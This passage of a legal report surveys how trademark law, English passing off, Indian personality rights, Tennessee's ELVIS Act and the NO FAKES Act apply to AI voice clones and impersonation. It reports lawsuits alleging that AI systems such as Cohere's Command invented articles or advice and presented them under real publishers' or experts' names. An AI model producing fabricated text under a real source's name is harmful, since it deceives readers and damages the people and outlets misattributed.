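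Oetken also had practical reasons for a narrow rule. Because the Lanham Act doesn't require intent, Sage might be able to sue a new voice actor whose natural voice happens to sound similar. This is a serious worry about human soundalikes, but it has less force against a clone that a company deliberately made from Sage's recordings. Oetken was also concerned that people can sell trademark rights. He mentioned a case in which the Cousteau Society asserted such rights against Jacques Cousteau's granddaughter, who was using his name in her business. A voice actor who signed away trademark rights in their voice might later need someone else's permission to work.

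The ruling leaves the singer in Case A in a good position, because the company used her voice to recommend its headphones. She would have more trouble with an app that lets subscribers make their own songs in her voice, because the voice is what they are paying for, as with the photographs in the calendar. She would need to show that the app's name or advertising suggested she was behind it. Tushnet sees the decision as part of a wider trend of courts paying more attention, since the Supreme Court's 2023 *Jack Daniel's* ruling, to whether a defendant is using something as a mark at all.

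### Can a celebrity register a voice?

Oetken also discussed an older case in which Elvis Presley's estate couldn't claim his likeness in general as a mark. The court thought the estate could probably claim one image, of Presley in a jumpsuit singing into a microphone, because his promoters had used it as a brand. Two celebrities have recently tried something similar with sound.

Matthew McConaughey has eight US trademark registrations. According to Sterba and Hintz, in *Celebrity Trademarks and AI Deepfakes*, they belong to his company, J.K. Livin Brands, and combine sound marks with motion marks, which cover short video clips. The best known is for his line "Alright, alright, alright" from the 1993 film *Dazed and Confused*. His lawyers applied for it in December 2023 and the trademark office approved it two years later, as CFJC Today reports in *Matthew McConaughey Trademarks ‘Alright,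 Alright, Alright!’ To Protect Against ‘AI Misuse’* (2026). The registration describes a man saying the three words, with the first syllable of the first two words at a lower pitch than the second syllable. Other registrations cover phrases such as "Just keep livin', right?"

Taylor Swift's company, TAS Rights Management, filed three trademark applications in April 2026. Two are for recordings of her saying "Hey, it's Taylor" and "Hey, it's Taylor Swift", and the third is for a photograph of her on stage during the Eras Tour (Schliep, *Look What You Made Her Do*, 2026). Cravens and Stott wrote in September 2026 that the sound applications cover specified entertainment services and had not yet become registrations.

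None of these filings covers a voice itself. If someone makes a clone of McConaughey say "I never travel without these headphones", a court would compare that sentence with the registered clips. The words, rhythm and pitch pattern differ, and only the sound of his voice is the same. CMS's *Can trade mark rights be used to take down deepfakes* (2026) considers a similar example, in which a fake McConaughey praises the law firm, and concludes that it would be hard to show enough similarity. It adds that McConaughey's own lawyers acknowledge the strategy is untested.

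The registrations also fit the problem poorly because a human impressionist who says "Alright, alright, alright" in a commercial might infringe without using any AI, while an AI clone that talks for an hour but avoids the catchphrases might not infringe.

Swift's choice of phrases looks more useful than McConaughey's. She might open a message to fans with "Hey, it's Taylor," and a fake chatbot or voice message could easily open the same way. If she obtains the registrations, she would have a good claim against a copy like that in a related service, but the registrations would not cover the rest of the conversation.

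Registering a mark creates a presumption that it is valid, so the owner can usually avoid the argument on which Lehrman and Sage lost. The owner may also be able to use the certificate to persuade a platform to remove a video without a dispute. But a star whose voice appears in a fake endorsement already has a federal claim under section 43(a) without registration. People who aren't famous would gain the most from the presumption, but they are unlikely to have a phrase that the public associates with them.

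### When the name belongs to a company

The first step is easier for companies. A newspaper's name, for example, is a conventional trademark and is clearly separate from any particular article, so the sign and the product don't merge.

*Advance Local Media v. Cohere* is the leading example. Fourteen publishers, including *The Atlantic*, Forbes, the *Guardian* and Politico, sued Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models. Its Command models can search outside sources before answering. The publishers say that when this feature was off and a user asked for a particular article, Command often generated an entirely fake text and presented it under the publisher's trademark.

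Cohere asked McMahon to dismiss the trademark claims on three grounds. She refused on November 13, 2025.

- Cohere argued that it hadn't used the marks in commerce, because customers pay for access to its software and only one user sees each answer. McMahon found it enough that the marks appeared to people on a free trial meant to win paying customers. She added that the invented articles could draw readers and subscriptions away from the publishers.
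- Cohere argued that the complaint didn't identify a single real person who had been confused. McMahon said the publishers didn't have to do that yet, or go through the Polaroid factors, because the marks in Command's answers were indistinguishable from theirs. She also noted that publishers have publicly licensed their content to other AI companies. A reader could easily assume that Cohere had a license too.
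- Cohere argued that it was only naming the source the user had asked for. Trademark law does allow a business to use another company's mark to refer to that company's product, a rule called nominative fair use. McMahon doubted that it covers articles the publishers never wrote. She agreed with their comparison to a company that puts Chanel's name on handbags Chanel didn't make, but left the final decision for later.

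Superhuman has similarly defended Grammarly's Expert Review as crediting sources. McMahon's ruling suggests that this defense works only when the source said what the software attributes to it.

The publishers still have a lot to prove. At this early stage, McMahon allowed them to rely on outputs their own investigators had obtained from Command. At trial, Cohere can argue that few real customers turn the search feature off and then ask for a news article. If so, very few people may be at risk of confusion.

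That evidence will matter at summary judgment, when the judge can decide issues on the evidence without a trial. Motions are due on December 18, 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026). In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their newsroom policies on AI, as Weld reports in *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* (2026).

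Other publishers have made the same complaint, but there is no known 2026 ruling on whether invented text under a publisher's name confuses readers:

- The New York Times is suing Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, over fabricated text shown beside its marks. It also objects when Perplexity leaves out parts of real articles without saying so. Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss claims in the case in April 2026, and the two sides were still arguing over that motion in May.
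- Dow Jones has a similar claim against Perplexity, which Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc v Perplexity AI Inc* (2025) describes. Perplexity's first motion to dismiss was about whether the New York court was the right place for the case, so the ruling on it in August 2025 didn't test the trademark theory.
- Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster have sued OpenAI over both invented and silently altered text. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* points out that this kind of claim could succeed even if OpenAI had trained its models lawfully, since it is about how the answers appear to users.

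Perplexity has suggested that citing a source doesn't imply affiliation with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*. That is a good answer to a complaint about accurate citations, because readers are used to seeing newspapers quoted by people who don't work for them. It is less convincing for a fabricated article, because the reader thinks the newspaper wrote it. The omission claims fall in between, because most readers know that most summaries leave things out.

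Some publishers avoid the question of confusion by claiming dilution instead. Dilution law protects a famous mark from uses that weaken its distinctiveness or harm its reputation, even if nobody is confused. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the *Daily News* and other newspapers proceed with dilution claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. In December 2025 he did the same for the publisher Ziff Davis, whose claim concerned answers that used its marks on text it hadn't written, as Sookman explains in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. Dilution is difficult to prove because the general public across the United States must widely recognize the mark. *The New York Times* could probably show that, but a regional newspaper would struggle.

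The bank in Case B has a simpler claim than any of these publishers. The chatbot uses the bank's exact name to offer the same kind of service, and the customer relies on it for that reason. If the operator can be found, the bank should be able to get an injunction quickly.

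## What does passing off require in Britain and India?

In England, passing off has to do much of the work that the right of publicity does in the United States, because English law gives people no general right to control the use of their name or image. A claimant has to prove three things:

- Goodwill. The public associates a name, an appearance or some other feature with the claimant's business.
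- Misrepresentation. The defendant leads people to believe that its goods or services come from the claimant, or have a connection with the claimant that matters to them.
- Damage. The mistake harms the claimant's goodwill, or is likely to.

Lord Justice Kitchin set out these elements in the Court of Appeal's *Fenty & Ors v Arcadia & Anr* (2015), a dispute between the singer Rihanna and the clothing chain Topshop. He also reviewed the cases in which English judges had refused to create an image right. In 2007 the country's highest court considered photographs taken secretly at the wedding of Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the law could protect the pictures as confidential information with a commercial value, so the couple didn't need a right in their own image.

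In an earlier case, from 1999, the Court of Appeal refused to let a company register Elvis Presley's name as a trademark for toiletries, because people bought Elvis products for the name and didn't care which company had made them. One of the judges added that "monopolies should not be so readily created". Passing off therefore leaves traders free to use a famous face, as long as they don't mislead buyers.

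### A racing driver and a radio

The leading case on false endorsement concerned a doctored photograph of Eddie Irvine, who then drove for Ferrari. In 1999 a British station called Talk Radio was moving into sports coverage and wanted advertisers for its Formula One broadcasts. It sent promotional packs to 981 people who bought advertising or influenced those who did. Each pack included a leaflet whose front showed Irvine listening to a radio with the station's logo on it. The station had lawfully bought a photograph of him holding a mobile phone to his ear and had replaced the phone with the radio.

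Mr Justice Laddie, the trial judge, asked whether a "not insignificant" part of the station's market would think that Irvine had endorsed it. He relied heavily on one recipient, Ian Phillips, who worked for a rival racing team and had phoned Irvine's manager to congratulate him on the deal. Laddie found that other recipients would have made the same assumption, and the Court of Appeal upheld that finding in *Irvine & Ors v TalkSport Ltd* (2003). It didn't matter that the station hadn't intended to mislead anyone. 5RB's *Irvine v Talksport Ltd*, a barristers' case note, calls the decision a significant extension of the law, since earlier claimants had lost because they and the defendant were in different lines of business.

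Laddie had awarded only £2,000, about £2 a leaflet. The appeal judges raised this to £25,000. They held that damages should equal what the station would have had to pay for a real endorsement, and nobody had challenged Irvine's evidence that he wouldn't have done one for less than £25,000. It didn't matter that the station had spent only about £11,400 on the whole mailing. An advertiser who clones a star's voice for a small campaign could likewise owe the star's normal fee, even if few people hear the ad.

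Suing was still financially risky. Irvine had turned down a settlement offer of £5,000, and Osborne Clarke's *Two steps forward one back for personality rights*, written before the appeal, estimated that he was about £300,000 out of pocket after legal costs.

### When is a picture an endorsement?

In 2012 Topshop sold about 12,000 T-shirts with a large photograph of Rihanna on the front, mostly at £22 each. An independent photographer had taken the picture while Rihanna was filming a music video, and had licensed the copyright to Topshop. Rihanna had no claim to the photograph, but she argued that fans would think she had approved the shirt.

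The trial judge, Mr Justice Birss, had no evidence that anyone had been confused. He accepted that many customers would buy the shirt without considering whether Rihanna had approved it. But her hair and headscarf in the picture matched the publicity for her recent album, *Talk That Talk*, so fans might think it was part of the official campaign. Topshop had also tried to link itself to her. In 2010 its competition to win a shopping appointment with her drew over 1,300 entries in four days, and weeks before the shirt went on sale it tweeted that she was in its Oxford Circus store. Birss found that many fans saw her as their style icon and would buy the shirt because they thought she had approved it. The damage was lost sales of her own merchandise and a loss of control over her reputation in fashion.

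The Court of Appeal agreed, though Lord Justice Underhill thought the facts "close to the borderline". In his view, neither the photograph nor the history with Topshop would have been enough on its own.

Kitchin distinguished endorsement from merchandising, which is the sale of things that carry a famous name or picture. He borrowed Laddie's example that nobody who buys a porcelain plate with a portrait of Princess Diana on it supposes that she recommended the plate. A claimant in a merchandising case must therefore show that the picture gives buyers a false idea about where the product comes from or who backs it, and that this affects their decision to buy. A vague belief that somebody probably got a license may not be enough, because many buyers wouldn't care.

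Much AI output seems to imitate people without misrepresenting a connection to them. *Minding your personal business*, a 2026 article by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes an AI music project called Bleeding Verse that reportedly copied the style and likeness of a Welsh band, Holding Absence. The project soon had a larger streaming audience than the band. If listeners thought Bleeding Verse was a separate act, the band lost listeners without any misrepresentation, and passing off doesn't protect against competition alone.

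### The singer, the bank and the phone call

The singer in Case A, whose cloned voice advertises headphones, is in much the same position as Irvine. She has goodwill, and the claim doesn't require her to be in the headphone business. A commercial in which she seems to recommend the headphones misleads listeners about her approval, and she has lost at least the endorsement fee. *Common law* (Fairhurst, 2025), a set of slides by a London solicitor, rates passing off as likely when a company promotes something with a synthetic version of a real person who is known for commercial deals.

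Under that proviso, Tom Waits, who refused on principle to do commercials, might find it harder to win in London than he did in California. Fans who know his views would be less likely to believe the advertisement, and he would have no past deals from which to calculate a fee. According to CMS's *Personality rights in the UK*, a celebrity who already endorses products is also likely to have better prospects. Waits could reply that a false endorsement does unusual damage to someone known for never giving one. Neither *Irvine* nor *Fenty* tested this, because both claimants already had endorsement deals.

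Case B, in which a chatbot claims to act for a bank, is simpler. The chatbot offers banking services under the bank's name, which is the oldest form of passing off. The customer relies on the chatbot because the bank seems responsible for what it says. The bank can point to lost business and lost trust as damage. The customer has no claim in passing off because the goodwill belongs to the bank.

In Case C, the phone call in a private person's cloned voice, the relatives are deceived, but the impersonated person usually has no business that the call could damage. A very modest business might be enough. In *Sutherland v V2 Music Ltd* (2002), a dispute over the name of a funk band, Laddie said that the law protects a small firm's goodwill as much as a large one's, but that a reputation known to too few people cannot support a claim. A music teacher could probably sue a company that sold online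 lessons in the teacher's cloned voice to local families. A call to the teacher's mother about bail money is different, because it doesn't trade on the teaching business.

CMS lists other claims a private person might bring, including defamation, misuse of private information and data protection, but most of them fit Case C badly. The caller's story is invented, so it reveals nothing private, and Fairhurst points out that privacy law has limited impact where the information is false. Data protection is more promising, because a person's voice probably counts as personal data, but the claimant still has to find the caller.

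### Voices and labels

*Irvine* and *Fenty* were both about pictures, so they don't settle whether goodwill can attach to a voice alone. The principle seems wide enough to cover voices. Kitchin wrote that nobody may present goods as another person's by a word or name "or in any other way", and he described goodwill as attaching to a name "or other feature". *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the British government also accepts that well-known artists may be able to protect their voices through passing off.

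The harder problem is proving that people recognize the voice. Rihanna is easy to recognize in a photograph, but listeners may not recognize a voice unless someone names the speaker. The singer in Case A is famous enough that this matters little. As under the Lanham Act, a professional narrator would need to be recognized only by the people the clone was aimed at. That group can be small, since Irvine won over a leaflet that fewer than a thousand people in the advertising trade received.

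A disclaimer can defeat the claim if it corrects customers' false belief that the person approved the product. Birss barred Topshop from selling the Rihanna shirt unless it clearly told customers that she hadn't approved it. On that reasoning, a company could use the singer's cloned voice if it told listeners plainly, before they bought anything, that she had no part in the advertisement. She would then have no alternative claim like the New York or California publicity claim.

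A label that says only "AI-generated" is much weaker, as it is under the Lanham Act. Talk Radio argued that its leaflet couldn't mislead anyone because the editing was obvious. Laddie hadn't noticed the editing, and he doubted it would have made any difference if he had. Phillips thought the photograph looked tampered with or set up, and he took this as a sign that Irvine must have agreed to it. A listener who hears a star's voice under an AI label could easily conclude that the star agreed to its use.

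The High Court had an opportunity to apply passing off to generative AI in *Getty v. Stability AI*, but it didn't decide that claim.

### How Indian courts go further

India inherited passing off from English law, but its courts also recognize a personality right. Claimants plead the two together, often with copyright and performers' rights, and ask for an interim injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. To get one, they need only a *prima facie* case, one that looks good on a first view of the evidence.

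Asha Bhosle, one of India's best-known singers of film songs, sued in the Bombay High Court over clones of her voice (*Asha Bhosle v Mayk Inc*, 2025). According to Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court protects Asha Bhosle’s personality rights against AI misuse*, Mayk, an AI company, allegedly offered the clones, and the other defendants included online marketplaces and sellers. On September 29, 2025, Justice Arif Doctor ordered the defendants to stop cloning her voice and exploiting her image without permission. IndiaLaw's *Music Legend Asha Bhosle Sues AI Firm and E-Commerce Sites* reports that he also barred them from passing off products as endorsed by her and told them to hand over infringing material for destruction. The order also provides for removing similar material after future complaints, subject to a right of objection.

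Doctor also took the provisional view that supplying AI tools which convert any voice into a celebrity's violates the celebrity's personality rights, as Verdictum's *Conversion Of Voice Into That Of Celebrity Violates Personality Rights* reports. An English court would struggle to reach that conclusion through passing off alone, because someone who uses such a tool to hear their own singing in Bhosle's voice knows who is singing and may have no view on whether she approved. In a similar, earlier Indian case, *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures LLP*, the allegation was that somebody had uploaded 456 of Singh's songs to AI tools, which then let users turn any text or recording into his voice, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

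The actor Aishwarya Rai Bachchan obtained an even faster order in Delhi. She sued a group of websites and other defendants for misappropriating her personality rights, infringing her copyright and performer's rights, and passing off, according to SCC Online's *Delhi HC grants interim injunction protecting Aishwarya Rai’s Personality Rights* (2025). Justice Tejas Karia ruled on September 9, 2025, days after she went to court. He barred the defendants from violating her personality rights or presenting their goods as endorsed by her. He also gave Google 72 hours from notice to take down the listed web addresses and asked two government departments to have them blocked within seven days, Verdictum reports.

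According to The Hollywood Reporter India's *Delhi HC Grants Aishwarya Rai Protection in Personality Rights Case*, the judge reasoned that misuse of a celebrity's identity causes financial loss and also injures the person's dignity. Passing off concerns damage to a business, not dignity, so the personality right would cover a humiliating fake that nobody mistakes for an advertisement. Such claims are becoming routine. In another 2025 suit, the Delhi High Court recorded almost the same combination of personality rights, copyright, performer's rights and passing off.

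### The missing defendants

The main objection to these orders is that courts often make them before hearing the other side. Karia's order was *ex parte*, meaning he made it without waiting for the defendants to respond. The Delhi High Court's *Aishwarya Rai Bachchan v Aishwaryaworld.com & Ors* lists lawyers for only one defendant. Courts have good reason to move quickly, because a fake video can do most of its harm within days and its maker may be anonymous. But the judge sees only the web pages the claimant selected. If one of them is a parody or a news report, nobody is there to point it out, and its publisher may learn of the case only after the page has been removed.

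The objection has less force in Bhosle's case. Maheshwari & Co, an Indian law firm, notes that three defendants had received notice and didn't appear, so it's hard to call the ruling unfair to them. Their absence does make the ruling a weaker guide to the law, though. The order lists lawyers only for Google, and Mayk didn't defend its product, so Doctor's view of voice-conversion tools is provisional, formed without argument from anyone with a stake in them. The same law firm nevertheless calls the decision an important precedent.

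Both orders also depended on the claimant's fame. Bhosle and Rai Bachchan are famous throughout India, and Justice Doctor relied on Bhosle's standing as a pre-eminent figure in music. Neither order shows that the private person in Case C could get the same protection.

### Should Britain create a personality right?

Two official reports in March 2026 accepted that existing British law may not deal adequately with digital replicas. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published the first on March 6. Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas* (2026) highlights its call for new statutory protection against unauthorized replicas. The UK government published the second, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*, after a consultation that received 11,520 responses. According to Wilkins, the government's position is that passing off may help stars but is insufficient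 for lesser-known artists and the general public. The government said it would explore options, including a new personality right, but did not commit to one.

The UK government has promised a consultation on digital replicas, but no launch is known as of early December 2026. In a ministerial statement on March 18, the government said the consultation would come "in the summer" (UK Parliament, *Copyright and AI Progress*, 2026). It repeated the promise on May 15 in its reply to the Lords committee, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. On September 1 it was still saying that it would consult (Figueiredo, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas*, 2026). Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the minister on October 13 to ask when the consultation would begin (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

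Performers are the most organized supporters of a new right. The actors' union Equity (2026) is campaigning for one, and TechRadar's *Actors assemble to demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action* reports that Kate Winslet, Cate Blanchett and Ian McKellen have signed an open letter calling for one. Bosher (2026) makes the fullest academic case in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, arguing that the current mixture of claims fails victims of disinformation, sexual deepfakes and lost work. Bosher proposes a right that everyone would have automatically and nobody could waive. It would last for 70 years after death, with exceptions for free expression.

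David Attenborough could make the same argument as Irvine if a clone of his voice were selling something. In that case, the remark by one commentator, quoted by Bosher, that there is "very little" he can do about voice clones seems too pessimistic. It is more accurate for a clone that only narrates a stranger's video under a clear disclaimer. It is most accurate for working voice actors, whose clients may replace them with a copy the public couldn't identify. Bosher cites an Equity survey in which 93% of audio artists saw AI as a threat to their job opportunities.

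Part of the argument against a personality right is that, as CMS warns, a law against unauthorized replicas could also catch parody, satire and political commentary. Passing off mostly avoids this problem because it requires a misrepresentation that damages somebody's business, and a sketch that everyone recognizes as a sketch doesn't misrepresent anything. A personality right would need explicit exceptions to protect such speech, and if it lasted for 70 years after death, it would also need exceptions for biographies and historical films.

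A new right would also be hard to draft. Clifford Chance asks how a statute would define a person's "style" and how the right would fit with existing ones, though it mentions Denmark's new law on AI imitations as a possible model. The bill outlined in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, by the Labour MP Onwurah, would ban creating anyone's "digital twin" without explicit consent, so it would protect the private person in Case C as well as the star. But the proposal covers much more than impersonation. Its provisional definition includes electronic representations that simulate a person's "cognitive performance", with features such as preferences, and the outline objects to the profiles that platforms build to target advertising.

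A narrower right against realistic copies of a voice or face would be easier to defend. If Parliament limited it to commercial uses, it would help the voice actors but exclude the phone call in Case C and most of the sexual deepfakes that make up a large part of Bosher's argument.

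## What do laws written for digital replicas add?

Some legislatures have written narrower rights of this kind. Under most of these laws, a claimant doesn't have to prove that the imitation confused anyone. Several also protect people who aren't famous, and a few apply to the company that supplied the cloning tool. Tennessee's law is the best known. A federal bill with similar aims has cleared a Senate committee, but Congress hasn't passed it.

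### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee adopted its publicity law to protect Elvis Presley's estate, but Fowler (2025) points out in *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* that the old statute didn't protect voices. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), known as the ELVIS Act, has protected them since July 1, 2024. It defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether actual or simulated. Because it includes simulations, this definition avoids the problem that defeated Bette Midler's statutory claim in California.

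The Act gives the right to "every individual", so a claimant doesn't have to be a celebrity. The voice still has to be identifiable, but the Act doesn't specify who must be able to identify it. A claimant who isn't famous would presumably call friends or colleagues as witnesses, much as the Lovo actors relied on people in their trade.

A defendant can be liable in three ways, each of which requires some form of knowledge:

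- Commercial use. This covers anyone who knowingly uses a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent to advertise or sell something, raise funds or solicit donations.
- Publication. This covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the use is unauthorized. The defendant doesn't need a commercial purpose.
- Supplying a tool. This covers anyone who makes available software or a service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the person hasn't authorized this.

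The publication rule is the biggest change for ordinary people. If a student posts a humiliating clone of a teacher's voice, the teacher has no claim under New York's section 50 but would have one in Tennessee, unless the First Amendment protected the clip.

In Case C, where a caller uses a private person's cloned voice to ask that person's relatives for money, the publication rule probably doesn't apply because the call isn't public. The commercial-use rule might apply, because it covers uses directed at anyone other than the person imitated, and a court could decide that a plea for bail money solicits a donation. No court is known to have ruled on this reading, and a lawsuit would still require finding the caller.

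The Act also lets a record company sue to enforce an artist's rights if it has an exclusive recording contract with the artist or an exclusive license to distribute the artist's recordings. This helps artists who can't afford a lawsuit, but the artist and the company may disagree about whether to sue over a particular imitation. Violating the Act is also a Class A misdemeanor, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

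The rule on tools fits an app that only turns the user's speech into one star's voice, but it fits a general cloning service badly, because that service's main function is to copy whatever voice the user uploads. The law firm WSGR wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how courts would interpret "primary purpose or function".

Liability could depend heavily on whether a court treats the tool as Lovo's whole service or as a single voice. The service produced narration in a range of voices, which weighs against liability. But the "Kyle Snow" voice had no function except, allegedly, to sound like Paul Lehrman. The Act covers any "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology", which seems broad enough to include a single voice inside a larger product. On that reading, a company couldn't avoid the rule by adding more voices.

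### The Johnny Cash commercial

The first major case under the ELVIS Act involved a human singer rather than AI. In August 2025 Coca-Cola began running a commercial during college football games that used a song performed by Shawn Barker, a professional Johnny Cash tribute singer. The trust that manages Cash's estate sued in federal court in Nashville that November. According to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025), the complaint alleged that an advertising agency had hired Barker specifically to make the commercial sound as much like Cash as possible. Mondaq's *Did Coca Cola Walk the Line* notes that the trust also sued under the Lanham Act and Tennessee's consumer-protection law.

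The case as alleged was very similar to *Midler*, except that the singer was dead. Cash died in 2003, but in Tennessee the right lasts for ten years after death and then continues until the heirs stop using it commercially for two years. Keeping a recording on sale counts as use, so the rights of a singer as popular as Cash could last indefinitely.

Coca-Cola denied the claims in May 2026, and the two sides settled in early December. They agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, which means the trust can't bring it again, and they didn't disclose the terms. The headline of Callahan (2026), *Johnny Cash Estate Reaches Final Verdict With Coca-Cola in Vocal Impersonation Lawsuit*, is wrong because no court reached a verdict. Fabretti (2026), in *Johnny Cash*, notes that nobody outside the settlement knows whether Coca-Cola paid anything.

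The settlement leaves open how far the Act restricts human imitators. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* warns that the Act's definition of a voice might even apply to cover bands. A claim against a tribute singer hired to sell soft drinks would be much easier to make than one against a band playing in a bar, but the publication rule doesn't require a commercial purpose. The band would have to rely on the Act's exceptions, which apply only as far as the First Amendment protects the performance.

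### Presley's heirs against Suno

A lawsuit against Suno, which makes an AI music generator, could produce the ruling that the Cash case didn't. Presley's rights holders sued the company in federal court in California on November 6, 2026. According to So (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*, they submitted almost 50 recordings as examples and say listeners can readily identify the vocals on some of them as Presley's. The suit also includes copyright claims, and the plaintiffs and a second group of rights holders together say Suno infringed 859 works.

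Henderson (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* that Suno replied that it doesn't allow prompts containing specific artists' names and screens uploaded audio and lyrics. If that is true, the rule on tools is a poor fit, because imitating Presley is hardly the primary function of software that makes songs of every kind. The publication rule looks more promising for the heirs, who would need to show that Suno itself made Presley's voice available to the public and knew it had no permission. The name filter is some evidence that Suno tried to prevent imitations, but it also suggests that the company knew its model could produce them.

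### New York and California protect contracts and the dead

New York and California have passed narrower laws, mainly for performers. Both limit contracts that let a producer replace a performer with a digital replica. Such a term is unenforceable if three conditions are all met: the replica would do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the contract doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. A performer with a lawyer can therefore still sign a very broad deal. Because these laws help people who signed overly broad contracts, they would have done little for Lehrman and Sage, who say they never agreed to a clone.

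Both states also protect the dead. Since January 2025, California has required consent to use a digital replica of a deceased personality in a film, sound recording or similar expressive work, and violators owe at least $10,000 in damages. The right lasts for 70 years after death. New York's section 50-f covers deceased performers for 40 years after death, and the state strengthened its consent requirement in December 2025. Neither of these laws protects living people whose voices are cloned.

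### What the NO FAKES Act would cover

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591), a U.S. Senate bill, would create the first general federal right over a person's voice and visual likeness. The details below come from the version the Judiciary Committee reported on June 24, 2026, which replaced the original text.

The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. It covers performances the person never gave and real performances whose fundamental character someone has materially altered. It excludes authorized sampling, remixing and remastering. The definition is narrower than Tennessee's. Barker's singing would fall outside it because it wasn't computer-generated, and so would the robot that evoked Vanna White in Samsung's advertisement, because it wasn't a realistic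 likeness of her.

Within those limits the right is broad. It belongs to every human being, living or dead, and the claimant doesn't have to prove fame, confusion or a commercial purpose. Claimants would have three years to sue from when they discovered the violation or, with reasonable care, should have discovered it. That would be much more generous than New York's limit of one year from publication, especially for someone who finds a clone by chance, as Lehrman did.

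In Case A, the singer whose voice was cloned to sell headphones would have a strong claim. In Case B, the bank would have none, because the bill protects only human beings. The private person in Case C would probably have no claim against the caller either, since liability requires making a replica available to the public and a phone call to relatives is private.

The bill also wouldn't cover a name attached to AI-generated text. Grammarly's Expert Review allegedly put Julia Angwin's name on advice she never gave, but she couldn't use the bill against it because the feature didn't imitate her voice or face. A scientist misquoted by a chatbot would have the same problem.

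### Licenses with an expiry date

Under the bill, a license to use a living person's voice could last no more than ten years. It would have to be in writing, be signed and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A child's license could last no more than five years and would end when the child turned 18, and a court would have to approve it. Union agreements that deal with digital replicas would be exempt from these rules.

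A living person also couldn't transfer the right itself, even through bankruptcy, which addresses Oetken's worry about actors who sign away the rights in their own voices. But a company could keep using a replica it had made under a license after the license expired, as long as it stuck to the original terms. An audiobook recorded with a licensed voice clone could stay on sale for decades.

The right would last ten years after death, and heirs could renew it for five years at a time if they had made authorized public use of the voice or likeness, up to a limit of 70 years after death. Presley died in 1977, so his heirs' federal right could last until 2047 at most, whereas Tennessee sets no fixed end date.

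### When would the maker of a tool be liable?

A company that supplies a product or service would be liable under any of three tests:

- It primarily designed the product to produce unauthorized replicas of one or more specifically identified people.
- The product has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that.
- The company markets the product for that purpose, or knowingly works with someone else who does.

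The marketing test goes beyond the wording of Tennessee's rule. A company with a general voice tool could become liable by advertising that the tool can make anyone sound like a particular singer. If a product triggers none of the three tests, the bill gives its supplier a safe harbour. The supplier isn't directly or secondarily liable when a user makes an unauthorized replica with the product and publishes it. Most developers of large AI models would probably rely on this protection.

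The Lovo case shows how much could depend on the meaning of "specifically identified". The company allegedly knew exactly whose recordings it had used, but subscribers saw only the name "Kyle Snow". Lehrman could argue that the software was built to reproduce one known person. Lovo could reply that a person isn't identified when his voice is sold under an invented name. Either way, Lovo's tutorials and promotional videos would expose it to a claim for publishing replicas.

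Outside the special rules for platforms, a defendant would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. A separate provision protects people who publish a purely coincidental lookalike or soundalike, but only if the person resembled has no public recognition or the voice or likeness has no commercial value. Google might not qualify for this protection in its dispute with David Greene over NotebookLM's voice, because Greene is a known broadcaster. It could still argue that it did not know the voice would sound like anyone else.

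### Notice, removal and money

A platform that hosts material uploaded by users would become liable only after a valid notice or a court order, or if it had deliberately avoided receiving one. The process would work like this:

1. The person imitated, or a representative, sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the person and the material. It must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and that none of the bill's exceptions applies.
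2. The platform removes the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". There is no deadline in hours or days.
3. It also removes later uploads that match the same file's digital fingerprint.
4. The uploader can object with a counter-notice, which needs a signature witnessed by a notary. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the claimant sues.

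The fingerprint rule would spare victims from reporting the same file repeatedly, but it may not be hard to evade. The bill lets each platform choose its technology, and the simplest kind of fingerprint changes completely if someone trims a second from the clip. The edited copy would then need a new notice. Apart from matching fingerprints, the bill doesn't require platforms to look for replicas.

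Anyone who knowingly misrepresents in a notice that material is an unauthorized replica would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. The same penalty applies to a false counter-notice. Someone who posted a lawful parody anonymously might not file a counter-notice if it meant finding a notary, revealing their address and risking that penalty.

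Claimants could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering a platform to identify an uploader. This could help with a problem seen in Indian orders against websites, which are very one-sided because the defendants are missing, but it works only if the platform knows who the uploader is.

The statutory damages depend on who the defendant is:

| Defendant | For each work containing an unauthorized replica | For each unlawful product or service |
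|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the removal rules | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| An online service that made no such effort | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Any other company or organization | $25,000 | $25,000 |

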